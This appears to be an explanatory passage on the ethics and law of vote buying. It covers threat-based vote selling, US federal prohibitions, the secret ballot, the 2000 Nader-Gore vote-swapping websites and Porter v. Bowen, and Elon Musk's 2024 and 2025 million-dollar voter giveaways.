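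A duty to vote for the common good does not rule out every sale either. If Ann believes that the status quo is best for everyone, she can take Bob's money to vote for it, as she would have done anyway. But only Ann knows how she would have voted without the money, so a law that allowed only such sales would be hard to enforce.

### Inventing threats

If people can sell their votes, they may gain by proposing things that nobody wants. Suppose Edith and Frank, who outvoted Grace on road repairs, could also vote to close her bakery. She would lose 30, and they would each lose 1 because they like her bread. They have no reason to propose closing it unless Grace can pay them to vote against it.

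When payments are allowed, two members of a group can threaten to close another member's bakery unless she pays them 10 each. If she believes them, she pays 20 to keep what she already had. She might also spend 4 on a lawyer while they spend 3 on drafting a plausible health regulation. The 20 stays within the group, but the spending on the lawyer and the drafting leaves the group 7 poorer.

Edith and Frank would lose by carrying out the threat, so Grace might refuse to pay. The threat is more believable if they plan to threaten other shopkeepers too, since closing one bakery could persuade the rest to pay.

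Defenders of payments can reply that majorities already have easier ways to take money. Posner and Weyl point out that an unrestricted majority can seize a minority's property, and that people waste time and resources fighting to be on the winning side. If Edith and Frank can tax Grace 20, they do not need to threaten her bakery.

This reply is weaker where the law limits taxation. If every tax has to apply equally to everyone, Edith and Frank can't tax Grace without paying the tax themselves, but the threat gives them a way around the rule. Grace would then need protection against laws that single out her bakery as well as taxes that single out her income. With both protections, payments would give Edith and Frank much less power over her.

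### What American law forbids

Two federal laws prohibit payments for votes. Section 597 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to pay someone "to vote or withhold his vote", or to vote for or against a candidate. The Voting Rights Act prohibits payment "either for registration to vote or for voting" when a federal candidate is on the ballot. Both laws apply to people who accept the money as well as those who offer it.

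These laws also cover paying people to turn out, even if the payer doesn't tell them how to vote. According to Hasen's Election Law Blog, such payments are illegal nationwide whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot. A café can give free coffee to everybody on election day, but it cannot limit the offer to customers who prove they voted.

Paying for turnout can help one party because the payer can choose whom to pay. If 70 per cent of a neighbourhood favours one party, paying 100 typical residents who would otherwise stay at home gains that party about 70 votes and its opponent about 30.

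The Washington Post's *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (2021) explains, however, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech allows candidates to promise publicly that their victory will put more money in voters' pockets. The law professor Pamela Karlan summarizes this by saying that candidates may buy votes "wholesale but not retail".

Hasen argues that other practices should be judged by whether the reasons for banning vote buying apply to them, rather than by how closely they resemble a cash purchase. He applies this test to trades between legislators, corporate elections, payments for turnout, campaign promises and contributions, and elections in special districts.

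*International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) describes how governments offer one another material benefits for votes in international institutions. This is legal and fairly routine, though it would be bribery or election fraud within a country.

### Buying a vote that nobody can see

The secret ballot discourages vote buyers even when the police do not catch them, because they cannot check how people voted. Suppose a campaign pays 1,000 people $20 each. Half of them would have voted for its candidate anyway, and half of the rest still vote as they please. The campaign has spent $20,000 to change 250 votes, or $80 per changed vote. If it could check every ballot and everyone kept their promise, it would pay $40 per changed vote.

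A secret ballot does not always stop a buyer from checking that he got what he paid for. A voter can fill in a postal ballot in front of the buyer or photograph a ballot in the polling booth. The buyer can also pay opponents to stay at home, because American records show who voted, though not how. In a small group, the result alone may reveal cheating. If Bob pays both Ann and Alex to vote against A and it gets even one vote, he knows that one of them has cheated him.

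Legislators usually vote in public so that citizens can hold them responsible. Public voting also lets legislators check whether a colleague has kept a bargain, which makes vote trading much easier in a parliament than in a general election.

### Swapping Nader for Gore

Some voters tried to trade votes anyway in the 2000 presidential election. Websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt. Each would vote for the other's candidate.

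In Quinn's simplified version of Florida, Bush led Gore by 490 votes to 489. If two of Nader's supporters had swapped votes with people in a safe state, Gore would have won Florida by 491 to 490, and Nader's national total would have stayed the same. Each trader had to trust their partner, since neither could see the other's ballot.

California threatened to prosecute the owners of vote-swapping websites. In *Porter v. Bowen*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the state had acted unconstitutionally. According to JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007), the court held that the First Amendment protected both the websites' matching services and the swaps. It rejected the state's argument that preventing corruption and fraud justified the threats.

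The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the court's reasoning that the state had an interest in preventing "illicit financial transactions", such as buying votes or giving legislators large sums in return for political support. But the websites encouraged people to trade votes only for other votes, not for money, and one warned users that it was illegal to accept payment for voting.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *One More Vote-Swapping Example* makes the same distinction between political favours and cash. Offering a candidate $10,000 for his personal use in return for supporting gun rights is a bribe, while offering him citizens' votes for the same support is ordinary politics.

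Wealth explains the line between swapping votes and buying them better than harm to outsiders does, because a billionaire and a cleaner each have only one vote to swap. An outsider, such as a Bush supporter in Florida, loses just as much whether a Nader supporter switches to Gore for a vote in another state or for $50. Lippert-Rasmussen's objection is also weaker against swaps, since both traders are trying to help the candidates they prefer.

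### Million-dollar cheques

Two recent American cases tested how close a cash offer can come to paying for votes. In October 2024 Elon Musk's political group, America PAC, began giving $1 million a day to someone who had signed its petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in seven closely contested states could take part, which gave anyone there who wanted the money a reason to register. The group supported Donald Trump but was not paying people to vote for him. The Justice Department warned the group that the offer might be illegal.

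Philadelphia's district attorney also sued, mainly arguing that the giveaway was an illegal lottery. The group's representatives said in court that it picked the winners as suitable spokespeople, not by chance. The day before the election, a judge allowed the payments to continue. The case therefore did not settle whether a prize for registered voters counts as payment for registration.

Musk came closer to paying people to vote in March 2025, before an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. He announced that he would give two people $1 million each to thank them for taking the time to vote. He then deleted the message and said the money was for spokespeople for a petition against "activist judges". Wisconsin's attorney general asked the courts to stop him, but they declined, and Musk handed over the cheques two days before the election.
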